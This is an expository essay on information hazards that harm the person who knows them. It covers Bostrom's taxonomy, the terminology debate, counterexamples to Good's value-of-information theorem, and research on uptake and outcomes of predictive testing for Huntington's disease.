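# Knowledge that harms the person who has it, and whether one can act on it safely

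## What it means for a truth to be harmful to know

The usual definition of an information hazard, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. Most people who use the term mean knowledge that would help someone cause large-scale damage, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. But some truths hurt the person who learns them, even if nobody misuses them. They can cause distress, weaken the person's negotiating position or make the person a target, and a few help bring about what they describe.

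Bostrom's clearest case is a mother on her deathbed whose only son is fighting in a faraway war. The son dies, and a letter with the news is on its way to her. She will die in peace unless the letter comes quickly, in which case she will spend her last days in agony and despair.

The mother faces two separate risks here. One is that her son will die, which has nothing to do with information. The other is that she will hear of it. To find out how much of her misery belongs to the news, one has to hold the death fixed and vary only the letter. Write V(dead, told) for how her last days go if he is dead and she hears of it, and V(dead, untold) for how they go if he is dead and she does not. The harm of learning is then

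V(dead, untold) − V(dead, told).

If we compare the mother hearing that her son is dead with her hearing that he is alive, we mix the loss of her son with the loss of her ignorance. If we separate these losses and V measures only how her days feel, then, oddly, the death does not harm her until the letter arrives, although the letter is plainly not what is bad about the death.

The subtraction makes sense only if she could have stayed ignorant. If the news is bound to come out eventually, Bostrom remarks, the disappointment is in a sense already "committed" when the bad thing happens, and a delay only postpones it. The fact must also stay the same whether or not she hears of it, as the son's death does. Some truths depend partly on what people believe. *Can knowledge hurt you* (2025), a script by Liu and Writer for the educational video channel Rational Animations, mentions a sports team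 that believes it is bound to lose and so does not try as hard. The belief makes the loss more likely, so we cannot hold the fact constant while varying the knowledge.

Bostrom does not conclude that the mother is better off not knowing. She may need to change her will, and a habit of hiding bad news may erode trust. On some theories of well-being, people's lives go worse if they are ignorant of what matters most to them, even if the ignorance is pleasant. Other theories allow that some knowledge is in itself bad for a person, most simply because the person has a basic wish not to have it. The mother's distress is enough to make the letter a hazard, but people who agree about the distress can still disagree about whether she should open it.

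### Bostrom's definition and his two ways of sorting

Bostrom's definition covers any risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could do harm itself or help someone else do it. He limited it to true information to draw attention to cases that are less obvious than the harm from falsehoods, such as a false report that a dangerous drug is safe.

An information hazard is a risk of harm, so the harm need not occur. *What are information hazards*, an introductory summary by Convergence Analysis, says that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. It also requires some specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise the term would cover all of biology.

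The definition also doesn't specify who is harmed or whether anyone else benefits. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the result may be good overall, but the information is still a hazard for the criminal. Calling something an information hazard therefore doesn't imply that anyone should suppress it. Bostrom set out to catalog the ways truth can do harm, and expressly left aside how common or serious they are. His examples show that a kind of harm is possible, but the evidence for any particular case has to come from elsewhere.

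Bostrom sorts hazards twice: by the form in which the information travels, and by the effect it has. The two sortings cross, so that one piece of information has a place in each. A threat might reach its target as a bare idea and damage the target's bargaining position, which would make it an idea hazard in one list and a commitment hazard in the other. The full catalog is long. These are the types that matter most to people who hold dangerous knowledge or try to keep it, with Bostrom's own examples:

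| Sorted by | Type of hazard | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Data | Specific details are dangerous | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Form | Idea | The general idea is enough without the details | That fission could power a bomb |
| Form | Attention | Someone points to a danger that is already public | Open debate about one's own worst weaknesses |
| Form | Template | An example invites imitation | A bad role model |
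| Form | Signaling | An act reveals something hidden about whoever performs it | Research on a topic that attracts crackpots |
| Form | Evocation | The manner of telling sets off a mental state | A vivid account in place of a dry one |
| Effect | Enemy | An adversary learns something and grows stronger | An army copies its opponent's new weapon |
| Effect | Commitment | Learning something makes it harder to bind oneself credibly | A target hears a blackmailer's threat |
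| Effect | Knowing too much | Others turn on a person because of what that person knows | Witnesses to a politically awkward death |
| Effect | Information asymmetry | One side of a deal knows more, and the market fails | Insurance buyers who alone know their genetic risks |
| Effect | Neuropsychological | The brain's structure turns an input into an injury | Flickering light and epilepsy |
| Effect | Psychological reaction | The news causes sadness or spoils a pleasure | The mother's letter; the ending of a film |

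Neither list has a heading for harm to the person who knows. The list of forms in which information travels doesn't specify who is harmed. In the list of effects, an enemy hazard harms someone other than the enemy who learns the secret, a psychological reaction harms the learner, and an information asymmetry can leave both sides of a market worse off. Anyone who wanted to discuss knowledge that harms its holder had to collect the relevant cases from several rows and name the group themselves.

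### The quarrel over "infohazard"

"Infohazard" began as a contraction of Bostrom's term "information hazard", but many people came to use it casually in the narrower sense. Wiktionary gives both senses and lists the narrower one first, defining it as information directly harmful to one who knows it, with the note "chiefly science fiction". Its example is a 2019 *Psychology Today* article that applies the word to any idea that harms the mind of the person who has it.

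Fiction probably did much to spread the use of "infohazard" for knowledge that harms the person who has it. The SCP Wiki is a large collaborative website of stories about a secret organization that locks away supernatural objects. Its informal guide, *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms*, defines an infohazard as something dangerous to know about, which can spread simply by people telling each other. The word was also useful because English has "secret" for what one person would rather another did not know, but no equally convenient word for what the hearer would rather not know.

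In the forum post *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed formalizing the shift in usage by reserving "infohazard" for information that a person would ask not to be told. Yudkowsky's example is a spoiler for a half-read book, which a reader might pay a penny to avoid. Such a payment is a puzzle for decision theory because, by Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision under certain conditions. Yudkowsky contrasts the spoiler with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing it would not hurt an ordinary person and might even be profitable, though society would much prefer that nobody knew. Yudkowsky settled on a new word, "exfohazard", for this kind of information.

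Georgia Ray, in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology* (2020), had proposed the opposite change, which was to keep "infohazard" for Bostrom's broad sense and call knowledge that harms the knower a "cognitohazard". Ray took the word from the SCP stories, but the SCP Wiki's fuller *Glossary of Terms* defines a cognitohazard as something dangerous to perceive, not to hear about. The SCP term for knowledge that harms the knower is "infohazard". Ray later conceded, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, that "cognitohazard" had not caught on, and added that people in biodefense still used "infohazard" in the broad sense.

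The term with the fewest wrong associations is "direct information hazard". Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used it in a 2020 lecture. Liu and Writer report that he distinguished three kinds of hazard. Direct hazards are knowledge that by its nature endangers whoever has it. A second kind does harm by upsetting some particular state of mind, as a spoiler does only to someone who wants to read the ending. External hazards include everything that helps people do damage in the world. Others have since used "direct information hazard" for the first two kinds, which both harm the knower, and Convergence Analysis, which found no settled term, counts it among the better candidates. The wider use is more practical, because almost all knowledge that hurts someone does so because of something else about that person, and it is hard to say which knowledge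 does harm "by its nature". A direct information hazard, then, is an information hazard that harms whoever has the information.

If "infohazard" covers both truths that harm the person who learns them and truths that harm someone else, a listener who hears "I can't tell you, it's an infohazard" does not know whose interest the silence serves. The speaker may be protecting the listener, like someone who puts spoiler tags around the end of a novel, or protecting a firm by withholding its trade secret. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and using one word for both cases would help those interests by making every refusal sound kind.

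### Three routes from a truth to a harm

A truth can do harm through misuse, through its effect on the knower's mind or body, or through other agents' reactions to what the knower knows.

Misuse is the familiar way that knowledge causes harm. A burglar who learns where a family keep their money, and when they will be home, has a better chance of robbing them. The knowledge harms the family, not the burglar. The defense is to keep the information from people who would misuse it.

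The mother's letter harms her through her own mind. Nobody exploits her knowledge, and she would suffer just as much if no one ever found out she had read it. Secrecy therefore doesn't protect her, because the damage is complete once she understands and believes what the letter says.

Harm to the body is harder to classify. Bostrom's example, which he lists under neuropsychological hazards, is a cartoon episode shown in Japan in 1997. A scene with a strobe effect caused mild symptoms in 5 to 10 percent of viewers and sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. Knowledge probably did not hurt most of those children. The light did the damage, and it would have harmed a viewer who learned nothing from the scene, while a child who only read in the newspaper that the scene flickered would have been safe. The SCP writers' distinction between perceiving and knowing is useful here. Bostrom adds,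 however, that some of the viewers may have suffered from epidemic hysteria. If so, a belief about the broadcast made them ill, and their cases belong with the mother's letter.

Blackmail shows how harm can come through other people's reactions. A blackmailer has embarrassing information about someone and could release it. Bostrom observes that no blackmail can take place while the target is unaware of this. Once the target learns of the threat, the blackmailer can expect a response and demand something in return for silence.

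Sometimes other people want to get rid of the person who knows, rather than extract a concession. Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, died in 1932, apparently by suicide, and the authorities announced that she had died of appendicitis. Two doctors declined to sign the false death certificate. According to Bostrom, a court later sentenced both to death in a trial supposedly about something else, and the state executed them.

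In such cases, the other party responds to a belief about what the person knows. The belief is usually right, but it can be wrong. Bostrom mentions the witch hunts of early modern Europe, in which a woman's *alleged* knowledge of the occult or of birth control may have raised her risk of being accused. Someone endangered in this way may be safe as long as nobody suspects them of knowing, which was never true of the mother. They therefore have to worry about every visible sign that they know, including anything they do in response to the knowledge.

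The same truth can cause harm in more than one way. A person who learns of a serious genetic risk may suffer from the news itself. In another case, which Bostrom imagines, buyers of health insurance know their own genetic risks but the law keeps insurers from finding out. People at high risk buy more cover, insurers expect this and raise their premiums, healthier customers leave, and in the extreme the market collapses. Bostrom calls that extreme unrealistic, since much of the variation in health has nothing to do with genes. Still, insurers would be raising premiums because of what buyers know as a group, so even a buyer who had never taken a test would pay more.

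### Acting on what one cannot unlearn

Most advice about dangerous knowledge doesn't help someone who already has it. The responses Bostrom suggests mainly concern whether to look for information or pass it on. The remedies Liu and Writer describe for small direct hazards, such as spoiler-free zones and content warnings, let people decide beforehand whether to read something. The SCP writers address this problem by having a secret organization give witnesses drugs that erase the memory, but nobody outside the stories can count on such drugs.

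Suppose someone already holds a belief that is dangerous to hold if it is true, and cannot unlearn it. That person needs to know whether they can act on it without harming themselves further, revealing it, or responding to a hazard that isn't real.

Painful knowledge is sometimes worth having only because one can act on it. If the mother has read the letter, she can at least change her will to help the people she leaves behind. But the blackmailer's target may make matters worse by acting openly, for example by paying, because this confirms that the threat arrived and that it works. Whether it is safe to act depends largely on whether anyone is watching for a response.

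Bostrom points out that clumsy secrecy can draw attention to what it hides, since a rival who notices the effort has reason to think the secret valuable. Liu and Writer give an example from 1945, when the scientists who had built the first atomic bombs published a general account of the work, known as the Smyth report. Between its first and second public editions, someone removed a few sentences about an effect in which certain products of fission made further fission more difficult. The effect had nearly kept the American reactors at Hanford from running. Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and inferred that the Americans thought the effect important enough to hide. Because the first edition was already in print, the deletion hid little from careful readers and gave them a clue about which information was valuable.

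The remaining danger is a false belief in a hazard, which can do harm even though it is not an information hazard on Bostrom's definition, which admits only true information. A person may lie awake over it, spend money on precautions, or break off a useful project. True information can even lead someone to such a belief. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who is committed to doing whatever a certain scripture commands and does not know that it commands him to drink sea water. Someone who tells him so tells him something true about the book, and he comes to harm because he wrongly believes in its authority. Similarly, clever people may really have described a threat that does not exist.

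The forum post *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* argues that information which is actually hazardous is fairly rare. Far more often, someone has an idea that is probably false but would be dangerous if it were true. The post calls such an idea a fork hazard, or "infohazardous if true", and gives unproven insights into dangerous technologies as an example. There is a reason to keep quiet either way, since repeating the idea spreads an error if it is false and a danger if it is true. But silence also misleads people, because onlookers who see others refuse to discuss an idea tend to conclude that it must work as described, or that the people who refuse are fools for believing it does.

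The argument for silence is weaker than it looks, because someone who discusses a false idea in order to refute it is not spreading an error. It also addresses only whether to tell others, so it doesn't help a person who already has the idea. If the idea is false, that person can still lose a lot by believing it. One reader of the post gave the example of the Northwest Passage, the sea route that European expeditions sought for years because of a belief the reader counts as false. Another replied that the failed voyages at least produced better maps. Someone who knows of a supposed hazard cannot always count on a similar benefit. To learn whether the danger is real, they may have to examine the idea more closely, and if it is real, that examination may be what harms them.

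## The taxi driver who knows the ending: can free information hurt a rational person?

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld describe a theatergoer who takes a taxi to a mystery play. The driver knows how the play ends and will name the culprit unless the tip is large enough. Many people would pay, but the usual theory of rational choice seems to give no reason to pay someone to withhold true information.

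The argument against paying is that hearing the name takes no option away, since the passenger can still see the play, go to dinner or go home. Someone who finds the name useless can act as if they had never heard it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician L. J. Savage on this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation". At worst, then, free information leaves a decision unchanged, and paying to avoid it wastes money.

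### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave this argument its best-known mathematical form in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). According to Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), Janina Hosiasson had already published a proof in 1931, and Frank Ramsey's notes show that he also knew of the result.

Good compared two ways of making the same choice. A person can choose now, or can make an observation first and then choose from the same acts. Write p(s) for the probability the person now gives to a state of the world s, u(a, s) for how good act a is in that state, and e for a possible result of the observation. Choosing now is worth

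max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s).

After result e, the person's probabilities become p(s | e), and they pick whichever act is best by those. They can't tell beforehand which result they will get, so looking first is worth the average over the results:

Σ_e p(e) max_a Σ_s p(s | e) u(a, s).

Good's theorem is that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. To prove it, let a* be the act that is best now. Given any result e, the best act is at least as good as a*. So, averaged over the results, looking first is worth at least as much as looking and then doing a* regardless. But doing a* regardless is worth exactly what a* is worth now, because the probabilities p(s | e), weighted by p(e), average to p(s). Looking first is worth strictly more unless a single act is best whatever the result.

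*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, X and Y, of ten marbles each. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. A person can bet, gaining 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0. Before deciding, they may learn which urn the coin has picked. In the simplest version, X holds only black marbles and Y only white ones. The table adds two versions in which the urns differ less.

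| Black marbles in X and in Y | Value of betting if it is X | Value of betting if it is Y | Value of deciding now | Value of learning the urn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the person who hears "Y" declines the bet and avoids an expected loss. In the last row, betting is right for either urn, so the information is worthless but does no harm.

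Hearing "Y" is still bad news, since in the first row it lowers the person's expectations from 1 to 0. But if we hold the fact fixed, as with the dying mother's letter, the news helps. Someone who faces urn Y without knowing it bets and loses 1, while someone who knows gets 0. In the second row, an unlucky person may hear "Y", decline the bet, and then see a black marble come out. The theorem is about what to expect before looking, so a particular truth can still mislead.

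The proof is valid, so anyone who wants to justify the tip has to find a condition that the taxi ride violates.

### When knowing or looking has effects of its own

Information is free in Good's sense only if looking at it changes neither the acts available nor what each act is worth in each state. The mystery play fails the second condition. Suppose the passenger values the play at 10 if the ending comes as a surprise and at 4 if it doesn't, and values dinner at 6. The passenger sees the play and gets 10 if the driver keeps quiet, but chooses dinner and gets 6 if the driver gives away the ending. The driver's silence is therefore worth a tip of up to 4 on the same scale. Savage's remark doesn't help here, because the passenger can ignore the name when deciding what to do but not when watching the play.

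Bradley and Steele say the same of someone who is choosing between *Murder on the Orient Express* and a walk. Reading the novel already knowing the murderer is a different act from reading it one step behind the detective. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) traces the problem to what the person learns. The pleasure depends on not knowing who did it, and hardly at all on who it was. If we suppose that the doctor did it, the play is still worth 10. It drops to 4 because the passenger now *knows* that the doctor did it, and the calculation with p(s | e) leaves out the fact that the passenger knows. Distress at bad news falls outside the theorem for a similar reason, because it comes from learning the news.

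Observing something can also change it, as when a birdwatcher steps closer to identify a bird and scares it off. In an example of Seidenfeld's, the favorable state has a probability of 0.75 if the person decides at once, but choosing to observe first lowers it to 0.60. Suppose a correct guess about the state is worth 1 and a wrong guess is worth nothing. Guessing at once is then worth 0.75, while guessing after an uninformative observation is worth only 0.60. Even an observation that pointed to the true state three times in four would only bring the value back to 0.75. Ignoring the result doesn't help, because the choice to observe has already worsened the odds.

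This is act-state dependence, in which the choice to learn or act changes how likely the relevant facts are. Good's proof assumes there is no such dependence, since it uses the same p(s) whether or not the person looks. In games, act-state dependence is normal because other players respond to what they think a player knows.

In harder cases, looking is a sign of what the facts are, though it doesn't change them. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. She has also put $1 million in a closed box, but only if she predicted that the person would take the closed box alone. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds an offer, which the predictor knew about, to look inside the closed box before choosing. Whether someone who looks sees $1 million or nothing, they will do better by taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so people who look will usually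 find the closed box empty.

Under evidential decision theory, one should do whatever would be the best news about how things will turn out, which here means refusing the offer. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, and looking doesn't move money that is already in place. A causal theorist would take both boxes anyway, so they have nothing to lose by looking. Whether the information is harmful in this case therefore depends on an unsettled dispute among decision theorists about rational choice.

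### When people cannot be sure what they will do with the evidence

Good also assumed that the person is certain that they will revise their beliefs correctly. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns e should give s the probability they previously gave it on the supposition that e was true. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that being certain of following this rule is a stronger condition than following it. A person may follow it every time and still have good reason to doubt that they will next time. They might have a stroke or make one of the errors that psychologists regularly find in other people.

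Neth's example is Ann, who knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if right and losing $2 if wrong, or not bet. Betting on either side has an expected value of minus 50 cents, so she plans not to bet. She can look at the first toss before deciding. The result doesn't help her predict the second, but she thinks there is a small probability ε that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and become 90 percent sure of tails after seeing heads. She would then bet. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, so she should decline to look.

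Since the information in that case is useless anyway, Neth adds a coin of unknown bias. After one head, Ann ought to give a second head a probability of 2/3. She can stay out, place a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or place a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she reasons well after seeing the first toss, she makes the moderate bet that the second will match it, which is worth a third of a dollar. If she makes too much of the first toss, she makes the reckless bet, which by her present judgment is worth minus $2. (At the 90 percent confidence Neth supposes, the two bets tie, so she has to be slightly surer than that.) The value of looking is

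(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is more than 1/7.

Neth then proves that anyone with any doubt at all about updating correctly should refuse free information in some possible decision, provided their mistakes have no connection with which act is best. The proof lets us choose the stakes to fit the doubt, so it doesn't show that such decisions are common. Ann should look away only if her doubt exceeds 14 percent, which is high for someone watching a coin.

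Free information could more plausibly hurt a worried patient whose blood marker has risen but is still in the normal range, or an investor who checks a portfolio every day. Neth gives both examples, along with a social media feed, where even true items may be chosen to influence what the user buys. In each case, a calm person can see beforehand that the evidence deserves little weight and suspect that they will give it too much.

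Unlike Ann, who may reason badly, the woman in Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* reasons well but can't tell exactly what her evidence is. She is about to glance at a clock with an unmarked dial and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can buy a bet on an odd number or a bet on an even one. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, she should buy neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she can't exclude are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident of an even number, buys the even bet and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the odd bet and loses again. She can work this out in advance, so she should not look.

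A natural objection is that she could work out the hand's exact position. Only a hand at 53 leaves exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, so when those are the open positions, she should be able to infer that it is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that she cannot tell exactly which positions her evidence leaves open, just as she cannot tell exactly where the hand is.

She might still notice which bet tempts her and buy the other one. To block this, they imagine that she sees the hand for slightly longer when it is at an odd number, which lets her read it exactly without noticing the extra time. She then favors the odd bet wherever the hand points, so she can't use her preference to work out which bet will win. She has an even chance of winning 40 cents or losing 60.

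The example depends on how accurately she can judge the position at a glance. If a glance left her 80 percent sure of the true position and 10 percent sure of each neighbor, she should look. Ahmed and Salow's argument works only if she gives each neighboring position a probability above 25 percent.

In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) gets a similar result without blurred vision. A visitor about to enter a room is 99 percent sure that a wall in it is red sandalwood. The other two possibilities, each with a 0.5 percent chance, are white sandalwood under red light and ordinary red wood scented with sandalwood perfume. Das assumes that a visitor who sees a red wall learns that it is red, while one fooled by the lighting does not, even though both have the same experience. Smell works the same way. If the wall is white sandalwood, the visitor still learns by smell that it is sandalwood,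 which rules out ordinary wood and raises their confidence in red sandalwood to about 99.5 percent. If it is ordinary red wood, they learn by sight that it is red, which rules out white sandalwood and raises their confidence by the same amount. If it is red sandalwood, they learn both facts and become certain.

The visitor's confidence will therefore rise, even though everything they learn is true. Suppose they can choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before entering, they should take the sure payment, because the bet is worth only 0.99. Once inside, they will always prefer the bet, so they should choose before they go in.

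The argument relies on a doubtful assumption about what the visitor learns. In all three cases the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. If evidence consisted only of how things look and smell, the visitor would learn nothing and would stay at 99 percent. Das rejects that view, partly because people can be wrong even about their own sensations, as when someone who expects hot water briefly mistakes cold water for hot. So the commonsense advice to look before deciding depends on a contested theory of perception.

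### Vague probabilities and dislike of risk

Good's person has an exact probability for everything, but real people often don't. Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup, and would sell it for no less than 90. At any price in between, Wheeler would neither buy nor sell. Many decision theorists think this is reasonable and represent the attitude with a set of probabilities, here everything from 0.1 to 0.9.

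Bradley and Steele use their urns again to show how this affects the theorem. This time the two urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them, but the person doesn't know how they are divided. Before learning which urn the coin has picked, the person can give black a probability of exactly one half, because any black marbles missing from one urn are in the other, so the bet is worth 1. Once they hear "X", the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. The same is true if they hear "Y". This widening of a precise probability into a range is called dilation. A cautious person, who judges each act by the lowest value it might have, will now decline the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, they would pay any amount less than 1 not to hear which urn it was.

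Bradley and Steele blame the cautious rule and prefer one that forbids an act only if some other act is better on every probability in the set. They prove that this rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free information but never requires it. Grünwald and Halpern defend ignorance more strongly. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, they argue that a person with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because this avoids dilation.

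A dislike of risk can have the same effect, even when the probabilities are exact. Ahmed and Salow use a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people choose $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11 over $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. If both options also pay $1 million when the number is from 12 to 100, the second option pays $1 million for certain, and most people switch to it.

If they first learned that the number was 11 or lower, the added million would no longer matter and the two problems would become the same. They would then have to be willing to take an option they had rejected in one of the problems. If they learned that the number was higher, their choice would make no difference. So in at least one of the problems, they have a reason not to ask whether the number is 11 or lower. Strict maximizers of expected value never have this pattern of preferences, which is why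 Good's theorem holds for them.

### Is there always a hidden cost?

Defenders of the theorem usually reply that every supposed exception involves an overlooked cost of learning. Once we count that cost, they say, the case is an ordinary trade-off between the cost and the quality of the decision. Wheeler reports this reply without accepting it.

The reply works for the taxi because the name would spoil the play even for a passenger who had no decision left to make, so the loss comes from knowing. It also works for Seidenfeld's example, although the loss there comes from looking, because the odds would get worse even if the person never found out the result.

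Ann's case is different because she could watch the first toss without any loss if she had placed her bets beforehand. Watching doesn't change what any bet is worth or which bets she can make. It can hurt her only by leading her to a choice she now thinks is bad. If information that hurts her in this way doesn't count as free, the theorem becomes nearly circular, because it then applies only to information that doesn't lead to worse choices.

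Bradley and Steele consider an extreme version of this move, which counts information as free exactly when the person would not pay to avoid it. Under this definition, nobody would pay to avoid free information, so the theorem could not help anyone decide whether to look. They prefer Good's own definition, because we can check whether the acts and their outcomes stay the same without first deciding whether to look. On Good's definition, the taxi driver's offer was not free, so it is not an exception to the theorem. Ann's coin toss is free, but she should still sometimes refuse to watch it.

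### Which failures a person can repair

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that survives their own examples. A rational person will make their act depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. This can't do worse than deciding now, because they can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is. They don't have to learn the answer, since they could, for instance, program a computer to place the bet based on it.

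A machine that read the unmarked clock accurately and bought the right bet would earn its owner 40 cents every time. Before the first toss, Ann could leave an instruction to make the moderate bet that the second toss will match the first. She would then get her third of a dollar however badly she reasoned afterward. The cautious person with the urns could place the bet before hearing which urn it was. Even the person who looks into Newcomb's closed box could do well if they could bind themselves beforehand to take only that box, whatever they saw. The predictor would have foreseen this and put the million in. In an updateless policy, a person chooses a plan of this kind as if before learning anything and keeps to it after learning.

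These repairs work because the harm comes through a later choice, which the person can settle in advance or hand over to something else. They can still work after the person has learned the dangerous fact, if the person already has a plan and trusts it more than their present judgment. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do once he heard the Sirens.

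Better planning can't help Seidenfeld's observer, because a machine that disturbed the world as much as a person did would lower the odds just as much. The observer has to find a less disruptive way of looking or do without the information. The theatergoer can benefit from the ending without hearing it, by asking a friend who has seen the play whether it is worth the evening. But the friend can't help once the driver has named the culprit. The theatergoer can then still choose dinner, worth 6, over the play, now worth 4, but can no longer have the evening that was worth 10.

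## The predictive test for Huntington's disease

A blood test can tell the child of a parent with Huntington's disease whether they will develop it. The test costs a few hundred dollars and is almost never wrong, yet most people who could take it don't. Good's theorem implies that they would have nothing to lose by taking it if the result mattered only through their later decisions, but many of them expect the knowledge itself to hurt.

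Huntington's disease is a degenerative brain disease. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 with involuntary movements, cognitive decline and psychiatric disturbances, and death follows about 20 years later. The cause is a gene on chromosome 4 in which three letters of the genetic code, CAG, repeat too many times. One faulty copy is enough to cause the disease, so each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it.

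The test counts the CAG repeats in the huntingtin gene. According to *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, anyone with more than 39 will develop the disease if they live long enough, and anyone with a normal number never will. A higher count tends to mean an earlier onset, but the test can't give a date. Before researchers isolated the gene in 1993, clinics could offer only linkage analysis, an indirect method available from 1986 that was 95 to 99 percent accurate. Testing doesn't change the gene, so a result can't cause the disease, whereas some warnings do cause the symptoms they describe.

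Someone who never takes the test still learns a little each year, because the chance that they carry the mutation falls as they remain free of symptoms. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, calculate that for a typical person without symptoms, this chance falls from an initial 50 percent to about 37 percent in their early forties and 12 percent in their early fifties.

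### Who takes the test

Zarotti and colleagues (2020) report that between 3 and 24 percent of people at risk worldwide take the predictive test. A study used by Oster and colleagues followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined. Over the next ten years, about 7 percent took it, and about 5 percent did so before showing any sign of the disease.

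*22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* reports 9,407 tests at 23 British centers between 1993 and 2014. The median age was 37, and the most common reason for testing, given by 70.5 percent, was to reduce uncertainty. Of the people with a 50 percent prior risk, 44.9 percent had the mutation, which is very close to the figure Oster and colleagues calculate for someone in their late thirties without symptoms.

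People who decline the test seldom do so because of money or time. In the North American study, 20 percent said the financial cost was an important reason and 8 percent said the same of the time it takes, while 60 percent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Canadians, who have national health care and less to fear from insurers, took the test only slightly more often than Americans. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) adds two other reasons, worry about the effect on one's children and fear of a bad result. The survey *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington’s Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* found that people at risk in Slovakia feared stigma and being unable to unlearn the result.

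Stigma and trouble with insurers, unlike dread, depend on other people learning the test result. Many Americans pay for the test themselves even though their insurance would cover it, probably to keep the result private.

### What happened after the results

Nancy Wexler, for years the best-known public voice on the disease, warned of the dangers of testing as early as 1985. In *The Tiresias complex* (1992), she argued that clinics needed special training and precautions before they offered a test for a fatal illness they could not treat. The main fear was that people who tested positive would kill themselves.

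The Canadian testing program provided the first good evidence. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 participants for a year. The program still relied on linkage analysis, so a result could raise or lower a person's estimated risk. The risk went up for 37 people, went down for 58 and stayed the same for 40. All of them had counseling before and after, and they filled in standard questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being before the test and again after 7 to 10 days, 6 months and 12 months.

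The people who received good news were less distressed at every follow-up than at the start. Those who received bad news showed no significant change from the start on any measure, though their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. The people whose risk had not changed did worst. Their well-being was below its starting level at every follow-up, and after a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups.

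People who enter a testing program and leave with the same odds have had a disappointment that people who never applied have not, so their results don't establish that uncertainty is worse than bad news. Bad news did less damage than expected among people who had asked for it, but this is little evidence about whether people who stayed away were wrong to do so.

An average over 37 people also cannot rule out a rare disaster such as suicide. In *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, Almqvist and colleagues (1999) sent testing centers around the world questionnaires about suicides, attempted suicides and psychiatric admissions after a result. Of the 4,527 people tested, 44 (0.97 percent) had had such an event.

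| Event after testing | People | Already had signs of the disease | Had no signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Attempted suicide | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Psychiatric admission | 18 | 8 | 10 |

All five people who died already had signs of the disease, so their deaths cannot be attributed to the test alone. *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study* (van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) notes that suicide is markedly more common among people with Huntington's than in the general population. Some of the 44 might have come to harm even if they had not been tested.

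Thirteen people without signs of the disease had a catastrophic event within a year of testing, and 11 of them had received an increased-risk result, which suggests that bad news hurt some people. If good and bad results had been equally common and had made no difference, we would expect six or seven of the 13 to have received an increased-risk result. This is not quite proof, because people who carry the mutation may have psychiatric symptoms before any movement disorder shows. The total could also be too low, since centers could report only the events they had heard about. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that such events were a common response to the test.

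Later research has not settled the question of less extreme outcomes. Zarotti and colleagues describe the findings as inconsistent for people who know they carry the mutation but are still well. Some studies report good adjustment after a year, and others report regret, a bleak view of the future and suicidal thoughts. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington’s* (2026) summarizes a synthesis of eight interview-based studies that describes fear and anticipatory grief before the test and, in many people, a renewed sense of agency after it.

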